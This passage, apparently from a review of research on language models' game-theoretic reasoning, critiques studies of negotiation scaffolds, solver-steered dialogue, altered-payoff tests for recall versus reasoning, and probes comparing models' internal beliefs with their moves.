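The workflow raised the player's own points in four of the six cases. Opus gained the most, largely because it closed far more deals. Only Sonnet playing Alice lost more than half a point. A weak negotiator can therefore gain from the workflow even if its opponent gains more, while a strong one may lose points.

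Hua and colleagues go further and argue that two Sonnet players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by dropping the workflow, but both do better if both keep it. This conclusion depends on a misprint in their payoff table, which lists 5.07 points for Sonnet as Bob when Bob keeps the workflow and Alice drops it. Their results list 5.70, and only 5.70 fits the joint total they report. With 5.70, Bob does slightly better by keeping the workflow when Alice drops it, so both players dropping it is not an equilibrium. A difference of 0.13 points over 44 negotiations could also be chance.

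A dishonest opponent might do more damage. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the update in step 3 assumes a rational opponent and that deception could mislead it. An opponent who knew the update rule could reject fair offers to convince the workflow agent that it must offer more.

### Simulated rounds of play

A scaffold can also try out moves before the model commits to one. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, built three such loops around Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023. In each loop, a program repeatedly tells the model what the opponent is likely to play and asks for a reply. The loops differ in where the opponent's strategy comes from and in what the program does with the replies:

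- In the best-response loop, the opponent plays the strategy from the previous round. The program tests the model's replies in simulated games and builds the next strategy from the winners.
- The fictitious-play loop works the same way, except that the opponent plays an equal mix of the strategies from all earlier rounds.
- In the response-oracle loop, the program keeps a growing set of strategies and computes the Nash equilibrium among them. The model replies to moves drawn from that equilibrium, and its most frequent reply joins the set.

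The games included an all-pay auction like the one described earlier and Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their troops among battlefields and the one who wins more of them wins the game. In Tennis Coach, two coaches each decide the order in which their four players will compete. These are the exploitability figures, where lower is better and only numbers in the same column are comparable:

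| Loop | Colonel Blotto | Tennis Coach | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Fictitious play | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Response oracle | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.059 |

In Colonel Blotto, an exploitability of 1 means that an opponent who knows the strategy can win every time. The best-response loop never settled on one strategy in this game. It cycled through three, each beating the one before it, as level-k players can. At its peaks, this loop also won more against the unaided model than the other two loops did. In the auction, the response-oracle loop was by far the hardest to exploit but won only as much as the unaided model.

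Low exploitability is weak evidence of reasoning. When Kempinski and colleagues asked Llama-2 for a move in Colonel Blotto without a scaffold, 12 of its 13 favourite allocations were easy to beat, and the top two left so many battlefields empty that they could not win. Yet the model's exploitability was low because it spread its choices almost evenly over all 45 possible allocations. Likewise, a player who picks at random in Rock, Paper, Scissors has an exploitability of zero.

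Kempinski and colleagues also prove that a simplified response-oracle loop eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes only that the model has some chance of proposing each strategy. The set of proposed strategies then grows until it contains every strategy, and the program computes the equilibrium. A random number generator would also meet this condition, so the guarantee comes from the loop and the equilibrium calculation. In Colonel Blotto, the program could have listed the 45 allocations itself. A good proposer may reach the answer sooner, and is more important when no program can list the options, as in a conversation.

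### A solver that steers a dialogue

Game-theoretic solvers need a limited set of actions, while a negotiator can say almost anything. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, deal with this by treating instructions as the actions, instead of sentences. In one of their games, Bob and Suzy trade fruit by email. Each has some fruit and a private value for each kind. The method has six steps:

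1. Before each message, the player chooses an instruction from a short list, such as to use a calm, assertive or submissive tone. A further option, "any", gives no guidance.
2. The model writes a message that follows the instruction. It could write many different ones, so the program samples a limited number and treats the result as chance, like a card dealt from a deck.
3. The other player chooses an instruction in turn, knowing the messages so far and their own fruit and values, but not the first player's values or instructions. The possible conversations form a tree, and each branch ends at a message limit or when a model judges that the conversation is over.
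4. A model reads each finished conversation and calculates the payoffs. If Bob gives up a banana that he values at 5 for two kiwis that he values at 3 each, his payoff is 1.
5. A solver works out how often each player should use each instruction at each point in the tree. The main solver, counterfactual regret minimisation, goes through the tree repeatedly, measures how much more each instruction would have earned, and shifts towards those that would have earned more.
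6. The program draws an instruction from these probabilities and adds it to the prompt, for example as "Use a calm tone". The model then writes the message.

Gemp and colleagues applied the same method to meeting scheduling, where the instruction specifies a day to propose, and to debates, where it specifies a style of argument based on logic, authority or emotion. They used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

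The solver can only choose from the list it receives. To extend the list, Gemp and colleagues have the model invent instructions and keep the one that scores best against the current equilibrium:

```
approximate_best_response(player, equilibrium, k):
    candidates = current instructions, with their scores
    repeat k times:
        new = ask the model for an instruction not in candidates
        score = player's expected payoff when player follows new
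                and the opponent follows the equilibrium
        add (new, score) to candidates
    return the candidate with the highest score
```

An outer loop adds the winning instruction to the list, computes the payoffs for every combination of instructions, and solves for a new equilibrium. It stops when neither player gets a new instruction. In the fruit-trading game, the loop added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". The equilibrium favoured a submissive tone at first, but the final one mostly used an assertive, angry or enthusiastic tone.

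The main results cover 200 generated games and use counterfactual regret minimisation with a fixed list. One measure is how much one of two players who always use "any" would gain by adopting the solver's strategy. The other is how much two players who follow the solver could gain by doing something else.

| Game | Gain from adopting the solver's strategy | Gain from leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
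| Meeting scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Adopting the solver's strategy gained about four times as much as leaving it. But both figures come from the trees the solver had worked on, and a solver is designed to keep the gain from leaving small. Leaving the strategy also only meant choosing other instructions from the list, so an opponent who could write anything might gain more.

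The payoffs are also estimates. In test conversations with known answers, the scoring model was off by an average of 14% of the payoff range when the conversation ended in a valid fruit trade. For valid meetings, it got the sign of the payoff wrong 16% of the time. In one example, it credited the players with a trade they had never agreed on.

The model often didn't follow its tone instructions recognisably either. Another model, asked to identify the tone of the fruit-trading messages, named the instructed tone 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For "submissive" it was right 17% of the time. The solver can still use an instruction that changes the payoffs in some other way, but we can't conclude that sounding submissive is what helped.

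A harder test is whether the strategy carries over to new games. Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the solver's choices, then let players in unseen games choose between its guidance and none. In the equilibrium mixed strategy, players chose the guidance with a probability of about 76% in fruit trading but only 44% in meeting scheduling. The guidance was therefore worth using in fruit trading, but these probabilities don't measure how much it helped.

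### Who did the reasoning?

Two of the four jobs of strategic reasoning, forming a belief about the opponent and finding the best response to it, help to compare the scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Who forms the belief | Who finds the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model, from a record it receives | The model |
| Negotiation workflow | The model, by a prescribed update | The model, by a prescribed rule |
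| Best-response and fictitious-play loops | The program, from earlier rounds | The model proposes, the program selects |
| Solver for dialogue | The solver | The solver, from a list of instructions |

With the solver, the model writes messages, scores conversations and suggests instructions, but it never has to work out what the other player will do. A good result shows that the whole system can negotiate, which may be all a company needs to know to decide whether to use it.

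*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) raises a related problem for elicitation in general. A procedure meant to reveal an ability may instead teach it, for example by showing a model how to multiply using addition. Suppose a model can add but gets 6 × 7 wrong, and a prompt then tells it to add 7 six times. If the model answers 42, it has shown that it can add and follow instructions, but it is doubtful that it could already multiply, because the prompt supplied the method.

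Each step of backward induction in the Escalation Game only requires comparing two numbers, and the workflow determines which two and in what order. In Hua and colleagues' TriGame, which has three stages of moves, GPT-4o reached the equilibrium in none of 10 runs without the workflow and in 9 of 10 with it. GPT-4o could evidently make the comparisons, but the result doesn't show that it could have chosen and ordered them itself.

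There is no sharp line between revealing an ability the model already has and installing a new one. A reminder to consider the opponent gives a model trained on textbooks almost nothing new, while a solver's output contains the answer. For scaffolds between these extremes, it helps to ask how much of the solution someone had to build in, and whether they needed to know the game to do it. The distinction matters less to a tester worried about misuse, who should count the installed ability too if anyone can download the workflow and attach it to a model.

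### Dividing the credit

Researchers can divide the credit between model and scaffold with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system and measure the change.

The most common ablation removes the scaffold, as in Gemp and colleagues' "any" baseline and Hua and colleagues' plain negotiators. If the full system does better, the scaffold contributed something, but the comparison doesn't establish whether the model contributed anything beyond fluent text. Both versions should also return their answers in the same form, since a change of format can affect the score by itself (see "Test faults that look like strategic behaviour").

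A researcher can measure how much the model's proposals contribute by replacing them with random ones, keeping the solver the same, and comparing the scores. This comparison is needed because picking the best of many candidates raises the score even when the candidates are random. If their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of k random candidates averages k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one candidate and 0.91 for ten.

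Gemp and colleagues did not run this ablation. For their method, it would mean drawing the new tones at random from a list of adjectives, then scoring the winners again on fresh conversations, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate. The exploitability charts in *Game of Thoughts* include a player who picks at random, but this is a different comparison because that player's moves skip the simulation that filters out bad ones. Given the convergence proof, the useful measure would be how many rounds the loop needs with the model's proposals compared with random ones.

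Another ablation puts a weaker model into the same scaffold, as Hua and colleagues' negotiations in effect did. Pairs of Sonnet players earned 5.41 more joint points than pairs of Opus players without the workflow, and 0.20 fewer with it. Hua and colleagues point out that the ranking reversed, but the disappearance of the gap is more informative, since 0.20 points is small and all three models were close to the maximum of 12.48. The workflow evidently supplied most of what Opus had lacked. It even made up for Opus's poorer beliefs about the other player's values, because different values often lead to the same best split. Opus kept the true values among its possibilities in 80% of cases, compared with 95% for Sonnet.

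The same kind of comparison can also show that the choice of model matters. Gandhi and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same demonstrations, but the models performed very differently on three-player games. Such comparisons are more common on general agent tasks, which "Controlling for elicitation in an evaluation" covers.

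## Recognising a familiar game instead of working out the answer

A model can make the right move in a famous game without using the payoffs or reasoning about the other player. Many textbooks and web pages explain that a self-interested player defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and language models are trained on that text. A model could therefore answer "defect" as soon as it sees the game's name, and its answer would be the same as if it had compared the payoffs.

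Recalling the answer to a well-known game works when the decision really is that game, but fails when it only looks like it. To find out whether a model is recalling the answer or working it out, a tester can remove anything the model might recognise, or change the game so that the remembered answer is wrong.

### Altering the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a prompt presents the chip makers' payoffs as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with A as "cooperate" and B as "defect". A tester can alter it in five ways:

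| Change | What the model sees | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the name | The same payoffs, with actions called only A and B | B |
| Draw new payoffs in the same order | 91, 60, 22 and 7 in place of 20, 18, 16 and 15 | B |
| Rescale the payoffs | Twice each payoff plus 1, so 18 becomes 37 | B |
| Swap the rows and labels | The old B in the first row, now labelled A | A |
| Change one payoff | 17 in place of the model's own 15 | A |

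A model that always answers B would pass three of these tests, so the two in which the answer changes are the most informative.

Changing the 15 to 17 leaves the model without a dominant action. B still earns more if the other player chooses A (20 against 18), but A now earns more if the other player chooses B (17 against 16). The other player's payoffs haven't changed, so B is still their dominant action, and a model that works this out should choose A. A model that mistakes the game for the Prisoner's Dilemma would still choose B, and so would a model that only averages its own payoffs for each action, because B averages 18 and A averages 17.5. The altered game can therefore also detect a model that calculates but ignores the other player's payoffs.

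In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's tests, Llama-3-8B cooperated much more when the prompt presented the game as a neutral task and left out its name. However, a model may recognise a game without its name. Ong found that GPT-4o identified the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from its description, and still called one of the actions "cooperation" when the prompt labelled the actions only X and Y.

Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of the named game. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's six random dilemmas, which had new payoffs and actions named Circle and Square, it cooperated in at most 1% of rounds in each. Familiar wording can thus keep a model away from the equilibrium as well as lead it there.

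New payoffs don't necessarily make a small game unfamiliar. There are only 144 different 2x2 games in which both players rank the four outcomes without ties. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses 2,416 generated 2x2 games and still describes their structures as abundant in training data. A model does some of the reasoning itself if it compares the payoffs, recognises that they have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma and then recalls the answer, as human game theorists do.

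Rescaling a game's payoffs should make no difference to a player who computes the equilibrium, but a player whose choices are partly random may respond to larger differences between payoffs. In the experiments reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the combination of model and prompt language explained 17% of the variation between conditions, more than the payoff scale did by itself. A tester who changes the payoff scale and the prompt language at the same time could easily attribute a difference in play to the wrong change.

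### Altered payoffs in repeated games

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changed labels and payoffs separately. It tested models including Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all from 2024 and 2025. One version of its 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma kept the payoffs but called the actions "stag" and "hare". Another replaced the payoffs with those of a Stag Hunt.

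The new labels had little effect on the stronger models but made Mistral Large less consistent. Georgousis and colleagues take this as a sign that Mistral Large partly depends on familiar templates. But it was already erratic in the standard game. Against an opponent that always defected, it averaged between 18.6 and 29.8 points depending on the prompt, while constant defection would have earned 32.

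The results of changing the payoffs are hard to interpret because many models could do well without noticing the change. Playing against copies of themselves, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B had cooperated in every round of the standard game, and the same behaviour earns the maximum in the Stag Hunt. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had often defected, and they often failed to reach the better outcome under the new payoffs. They may have missed the change, but hunting hare is also sensible for a player who doubts that its partner will hunt stag.

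The study's version of Rock, Paper, Scissors is a better test because it changes the equilibrium. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when Rock meets Paper. The usual answer of playing each action one-third of the time is now wrong, since an opponent who always plays Paper gains an average of (3 + 0 - 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point per round against it. In the new equilibrium, each player chooses Rock 20% of the time, Paper 20% and Scissors 60%. Against this mix, Rock earns an average of -3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0, and the other two actions also earn 0.

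Many of the models kept playing each move about one-third of the time, as they would if they were recalling an answer, but a model that had no idea what to do might play the same way. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because two players average zero points whether they both use equal thirds or both use the equilibrium.

### Random matrices

Nie and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, is perfectly accurate on textbook games. They then removed names, stories and familiar payoffs by giving it random zero-sum matrices, in sizes from 2x2 upwards, with whole-number payoffs from -9 to 9. They asked for both players' equilibrium probabilities, and the model had to reply with only a JSON object containing two lists of numbers.

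For each of 50 games per size, the researchers drew four answers and counted a success if the best of them had a normalised exploitability below 0.10. They compared the untrained model with two trained versions, neither of which saw a game larger than 3x3 in training:

- One version learned from random matrices paired with equilibria that a solver had computed.
- The other never saw an equilibrium. It proposed strategies and received a reward that rose as their exploitability fell.

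They also scored two simple rules. One gives every action the same probability. The other, maximin, picks the row whose worst payoff is highest and the column whose largest payoff to the row player is lowest, and plays both with certainty.

| Method | 2x2 | 3x3 | 5x5 | 7x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Untrained, with three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
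| Equal probabilities | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Maximin | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on solutions | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on exploitability | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the untrained model recalls memorised answers, while training teaches it to compute approximate equilibria. The training results rule out memorised solutions, because the matrices were new and many were larger than any in training. But the table overstates the trained models' advantage over maximin, because they had four attempts and the true score was used to choose which one counted, while maximin gives a single answer. On first answers alone, the version trained on solutions succeeded in 84% of 3x3 games, 33% of 5x5 games and 12% of 7x7 games, only slightly better than maximin. The version trained on exploitability did worse than maximin at all three sizes.

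Nie and colleagues also checked whether shuffling or rescaling a matrix changed a trained model's reward. The average change was between 0.02 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is small but not negligible, because the threshold for success is only 0.10 below a perfect score.

### The padding experiment

The trained models almost always failed on random 12x12 matrices. To find out why, Nie and colleagues hid 3x3 games inside larger ones by adding rows and columns. The new rows gave the row player lower payoffs than any in the original game. The new columns, when played against the original rows, gave the row player higher payoffs than any in the original game. A sensible row player never uses the new rows. Once those are ruled out, a sensible column player never uses the new columns, which leaves only the original 3x3 game.

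The version trained on solutions succeeded in 95% of these padded 12x12 games, compared with 1% of ordinary 12x12 games. The untrained model solved none of them. In a separate test, 3x3 prompts were padded with irrelevant text to the length of 12x12 prompts, and the success rate was still 83%. Prompt length therefore can't explain the failures on large matrices, and neither can answer length alone. Nie and colleagues conclude that the remaining causes are the difficulty of the strategy and of writing long lists of probabilities. Training on 3x3 to 5x5 games raised success on 7x7 games to 62%, but the resulting model could no longer write a valid answer for 12x12 games.

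They also placed 3x3 games in the top-left corner of matrices that were otherwise random, and success fell to 6%. They argue that this rules out shortcuts based on spotting the small game, but at least one remains possible. A model could always solve the top-left 3x3 block and give every other action zero probability. This would fail with random padding, because the extra rows and columns change the equilibrium, but it would succeed with dominated rows and columns if the original game was in the top-left corner there too. Shuffling the rows and columns of the padded games would test for this. The padding also widens the payoff range, which makes the success threshold easier to meet.

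### How far a payoff has to change

Nie and colleagues prove a bound that is useful for designing altered-payoff tests. If both players' strategies stay fixed and no payoff changes by more than d, exploitability changes by at most 2d. This follows from the formula max(Aq) - min(pA), since each term is an average of payoffs and can't move by more than d. The equilibrium, however, can change abruptly. If every payoff is zero, any strategy is an equilibrium, but even a tiny Matching Pennies pattern in the payoffs makes 50/50 the only one.

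The bound implies that, under this scoring, small changes to a game can't show whether a model is recalling the answer. In a matrix with payoffs from -9 to 9, changing one payoff by 1 leaves the old equilibrium with a normalised exploitability of at most 0.06. A model that repeated the old answer would still pass, so a tester has to make a larger change or score the probabilities directly.

The researchers expected the same smoothness to help training on exploitability carry over to other kinds of payoffs. But when they repeated the experiment with payoffs drawn from a bell curve, the version trained on solutions did better in 8x8 games, averaging 49% compared with 36% for the version trained on exploitability.

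### No ability, or no room to work?

The untrained model's 34% on 2x2 games is weaker than it looks, because about two-thirds of random 2x2 zero-sum games have a stable pair of actions and need no mixing. This is also why maximin does so well. Ignoring ties, a game lacks a stable pair only when its two largest payoffs lie on a diagonal, like the 3 and 1 in the game worked out earlier, and only two of the six possible pairs of cells are diagonals.

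A program that ignored the payoffs and picked one action for each player at random would also do fairly well. With four attempts, it would pick the stable pair at least once in 1 - (3/4)^4 = 68% of the games that have one, or about 46% of all games. Qwen3.5-9B did no better.

Such a low score fits the claim that the model wasn't computing anything, but it also fits a model that often failed to give a valid answer. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gave valid answers only 8% of the time under the same format and succeeded in about 1% of games. Nie and colleagues don't treat that result as a test of its reasoning. They don't report how often the untrained Qwen3.5-9B gave valid answers, so invalid answers may account for some of its failures too.

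Even a valid answer left no room for working. Finding a mixed equilibrium takes several steps of arithmetic, and a model that must begin with the list of probabilities has to do all of them before it writes anything. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave xAI's Grok room to write a proof, and Grok solved a zero-sum game with rows (5, 6) and (7, 4). It checked that no pair of fixed actions was stable, set 7 - 2p equal to 4 + 2p, and correctly found p = 3/4 and a value of 11/2. This is a single example from a different model, but the game had no name or story either.

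Nie and colleagues report results for a prompt with space for working only on 12x12 matrices, where the model succeeded in 4% of games. This is little evidence about 2x2 matrices, which need far less calculation. The trained versions of the model managed the small games without space for working, so those games can be solved without it. However, training may have taught the model to do in one step what it could already do with written working.

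The comparison with textbook games is also flawed, because the name, the payoffs and the type of game all changed together. The games that Nie and colleagues mention, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, are not zero-sum, while all the random matrices are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model only has to find a dominant action, which is easier than finding a mixed strategy.

### Why solved examples can hurt

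Three solved examples reduced successes on 2x2 games from 17 to 5 out of 50, too large a drop to be chance. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples made the model match templates, but they didn't test this. Their suggestion is plausible because a model that gave the same answer to every matrix would succeed in about 17% of games if it named one action for each player, and in 18% if it used equal probabilities. Five successes out of 50 is consistent with either rate, so the model may have copied an answer from the examples and ignored the new matrix.

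The examples presumably paired each matrix with its equilibrium and left out the calculation. An answer such as 3/7 doesn't show how to calculate it from payoffs of 3, -1, -2 and 1, so the easiest thing to imitate is the numbers themselves. A demonstration of a procedure gives the model steps it can repeat with new payoffs. Such demonstrations took an older model from guessing to a perfect score in Gandhi and colleagues' 2x2 games. That contrast doesn't establish that showing the steps made the difference, because their study also used a different model, easier games and answers that named a single action.

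An experiment could settle the question by giving Qwen3.5-9B the same matrices under every combination of three conditions:

- The prompt gives the game's usual name or no name, for matrices that have one.
- The model either answers in JSON immediately or writes out its working first.
- The prompt contains no examples, examples with answers only, examples with the full calculation, or examples whose answers belong to other matrices.

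The researchers would score the model's first answer, count invalid answers separately, and split the results between games with and without a stable pair of actions. If the model did as well on unnamed games as on named ones once it had space for working, poor elicitation mostly explained the original failure. If it still failed on unnamed matrices but solved the same ones when it saw the name, recall would be the better explanation. If its answers moved towards the mismatched answers in the examples, it was copying the examples.

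### Newer and larger models on unfamiliar games

A failure by a 9-billion-parameter model is not evidence about the strongest systems. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) tested four open models on all 144 2x2 games, so their results don't depend on a few famous games. The models chose the action game theory prescribes in 71 to 89% of cases, but they only had to choose between two actions, not work out a mixed strategy.

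Three of the four, versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, seemed to rely on averaging. They tended to choose whichever action had the higher average payoff against an opponent who picks at random, and they chose at chance level when the averages were equal. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity which action its own payoffs favoured, but not which one the opponent's payoffs favoured. These three models respond to payoffs, so they aren't just recalling answers, but they would probably fail the Prisoner's Dilemma with 17 in place of 15. GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scored almost perfectly in the games that a player can solve by ruling out dominated actions. Its choices fitted a reasoning depth of about 2, compared with about 1 for the others.

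The strongest evidence against recall comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which uses a program to generate new two-player betting games with hidden cards. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, can risk a chip to peek at one of the opponent's cards, and loses three points for every King at the end. No textbook contains its solution. Shadarevian and colleagues note that a model can still use general strategic knowledge in such a game, which is what they want to measure.

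The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play both sides of each against an equilibrium player. Because the models played both sides, their best possible average result was zero. The five frontier models almost broke even, losing 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra made a move with zero regret in 99.1% of its scored decisions, meaning no other move would have earned more on average against the equilibrium player.

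Frontier models could also find a best response when they knew the opponent's strategy. In five solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues told the models exactly how a programmed opponent would play. On a scale from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, the frontier models scored between 0.98 and 1.02 (sampling error can push a score above 1). Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.53, so some models still have the older difficulty of acting on an opponent's known strategy, though the best ones do not.

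A model can break even against an equilibrium player without mixing its actions, because always playing one action from the equilibrium mix also counts as zero regret. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models rarely randomised and that the strongest almost always gave the same answer. They estimate that an opponent could exploit this predictability to gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models. But the estimate covers predictable play at only some decisions and assumes the model plays the equilibrium at the rest, so an opponent who exploited every predictable move might gain more.

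Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested predictability directly by changing one prize in an unnamed version of Matching Pennies. The row player wants to match the column player's choice, and the column player wants to avoid a match. In one version, the payoffs in dollars are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

The basic version has a payoff of 20 in place of the 80, and both players should choose 50/50. Raising that payoff to 80 doesn't change the row player's equilibrium mix, because that mix only has to make the column player indifferent and the column player's payoffs haven't changed. The column player's probability of Left has to fall from 1/2 to 1/8 to keep the row player indifferent between Top and Bottom.

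Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models all favoured Top, the option with their own largest prize. With reasoning turned on, they chose it in 95 to 99.7% of runs, close to the 96% that Goeree and Holt found in people in 2001. Recall of the textbook answer can't explain this, because that answer is for the row player to choose Top only half the time.

Choosing Top wasn't necessarily a bad decision, though. As the column player, GPT-6 Luna chose Left 23% of the time. Against a column player who does that, Top earns about $26 on average and Bottom about $18. Luna's play as the column player is harder to defend, because it should always choose Right against a row player who nearly always chooses Top.

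With the basic payoffs, the three commercial models picked whichever action was listed first in at least 348 of 360 runs. They chose Top about half the time, as in equilibrium, but only because Foster listed it first in half the prompts.

The equilibrium opponents in GENSTRAT don't exploit such habits, so a model could break even against them and still lose to an opponent who learns its pattern. None of these studies asked a frontier model to state the equilibrium probabilities of a random matrix, so the strongest models have no result directly comparable to Qwen3.5-9B's 34%.

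## When stated beliefs, explanations and moves do not match

A model can describe the right strategy for a game and then play something else. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) asked Mistral v0.3, an older open model, for the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, a game in which each player chooses heads or tails. The model correctly answered that both players should choose heads half the time. But when asked to play, it chose heads in 77.9% of 1,000 runs, and in 81.6% when the prompt also told it to play the equilibrium.

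One run is almost no evidence about a mix, and ten are too few, since a fair coin lands heads at least eight times in ten about 5% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, a fair coin lands heads between about 470 and 530 times in 95% of cases, so 779 rules out a 50/50 mix. Runs in fresh sessions measure only the mix. They cannot show whether moves follow a pattern within a long game, such as strict alternation, which produces heads half the time but is easy to beat.

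Either side is a best response to a 50/50 opponent, so favouring heads isn't irrational in itself. Mistral failed more clearly by not following an explicit instruction to mix. An opponent who knew that it favoured heads could also win 77.9% of rounds.

Silva then asked the model to make its choice in Python, and it wrote code that picks heads or tails with equal probability. Running this code plays the equilibrium exactly. When the model answers directly, it chooses heads with whatever probability it assigns to that word, which may not be 50% even if the model can state that it should be.

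The code was less successful when Silva raised the opponent's prize for two heads from 1 point to 7. This change lowers the model's equilibrium probability of heads to 1/5, but its code still used 1/2, perhaps because the model reproduced the textbook answer. The mistake did not lower the model's expected score, because its own payoffs had not changed and choosing heads half the time still guarantees an average of zero. Foster's tests showed that newer models also have trouble mixing.

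### Reading a belief from inside the model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared a model's words and moves with the information in its internal activity. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game:

- In repeated two-action games with random payoffs, the model faces an opponent who chooses A with a fixed probability. The model sees the past moves but not the probability.
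- In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the fourth tries to blend in before the players vote on who doesn't know the word.

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to read the model's internal activity. A linear probe is a set of weights that turns the numbers in one of the model's layers into an estimate of a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card. They fitted the weights on games where they knew the answer, then tested them on new games. They read the layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model about the same facts in words.

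The five hidden facts were the opponent's mix of actions, the equilibrium of a new zero-sum game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the player who didn't know it. The probes were more accurate than the model's stated answers for every fact except the secret word. The researchers could not use a standard trained probe for the secret word, so they compared the layer with the model's representation of each candidate word.

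The comparison favours the probes because they learned from thousands of games with correct answers, while the model had to answer without examples or room for working. The probes might also have done the inference themselves rather than reading it from the model. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw information in the prompt. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, so the model's own processing must have supplied part of that calculation. It did almost as well as the internal probe at estimating the opponent's mix of moves, since a count of past moves is a good estimate.

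A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. Sobotka and colleagues call that information an "internal belief" and test separately whether the model acts on it.

### From belief to move

For 1,000 of the repeated two-action games, a program used the decoded estimate of the opponent's mix of actions to compute the best response. That response earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of these games.

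That percentage counts gains of any size. The program's choice was compared with the model's full set of action probabilities, so a model that picked the better action 90% of the time would still have fallen short. Average payoffs better show the size of the loss. If choosing at random earned 5 points per round and the best possible play earned 6, Llama's own play would earn 5.34, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would earn about 5.98. The models also earned less than they would have by best-responding to the beliefs they stated in words.

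A count of past moves predicts this opponent almost as well as the probe does, so the gap doesn't depend on any hidden insight. The models failed to make full use of information stated in the prompt.

Llama's moves did not always match its decoded beliefs, partly because it favored the option labeled A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, Llama gave B a much lower probability. It still favored A when B came first in the list.

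Sobotka and colleagues then wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This reduced the letter bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it did not consistently raise the models' payoffs. They also steered the internal activity towards a different belief, much as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered it along the direction that favours cooperation. In the repeated games, steering moved choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

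In another test, the model had to work out which of two types its opponent was. The probes were least accurate when the types differed only in their payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time in that condition, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may act on the history directly, without forming a belief about the type. The scoring could also explain this result. The opponents in this condition seem to have played the mixed equilibrium of their payoff matrix, which gives the other player the same expected payoff from either move. In the sample prompt, A and B both earn about 6.37 points against the first type. Either answer is then a best response, so the score depends on how the scoring program breaks ties. If it breaks them in favour of A, Llama would score higher because it prefers that letter.

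### What a one-letter answer leaves out

The main prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of its action. Before writing anything, the model therefore had to estimate how often the opponent would play each action, work out the average payoff of each of its own two actions and compare them. The results show what these models tend to do when they answer immediately. The models might act on their beliefs if they could write them down and calculate first. The same objection applies to Nie and colleagues' test of Qwen3.5-9B on random matrices.

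Sobotka and colleagues repeated the verbal tests with GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly, and with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which first reasoned in a scratchpad. GPT-5.4 mini still had a letter bias, this time towards B. The bias mostly disappeared in the two reasoning models, which also stated more accurate beliefs in nearly every test. Because these are different models, the scratchpad may not be the only cause, but the results fit the idea that the one-letter prompt hid some ability.

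GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its expected payoff by best-responding to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of trials with two actions, but in 28.1% of trials with three. Some increase is natural, because a player who guesses misses the best action half the time with two actions and two-thirds of the time with three. But that is an increase of only a third, while GPT-5.4 mini's rate more than tripled. The payoff comparison did not include the reasoning models, so we don't know whether reasoning prevents this mismatch between beliefs and moves in larger games.

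### Forming a belief and using one

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, found much better use of beliefs when the prompt supplied them. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three games:

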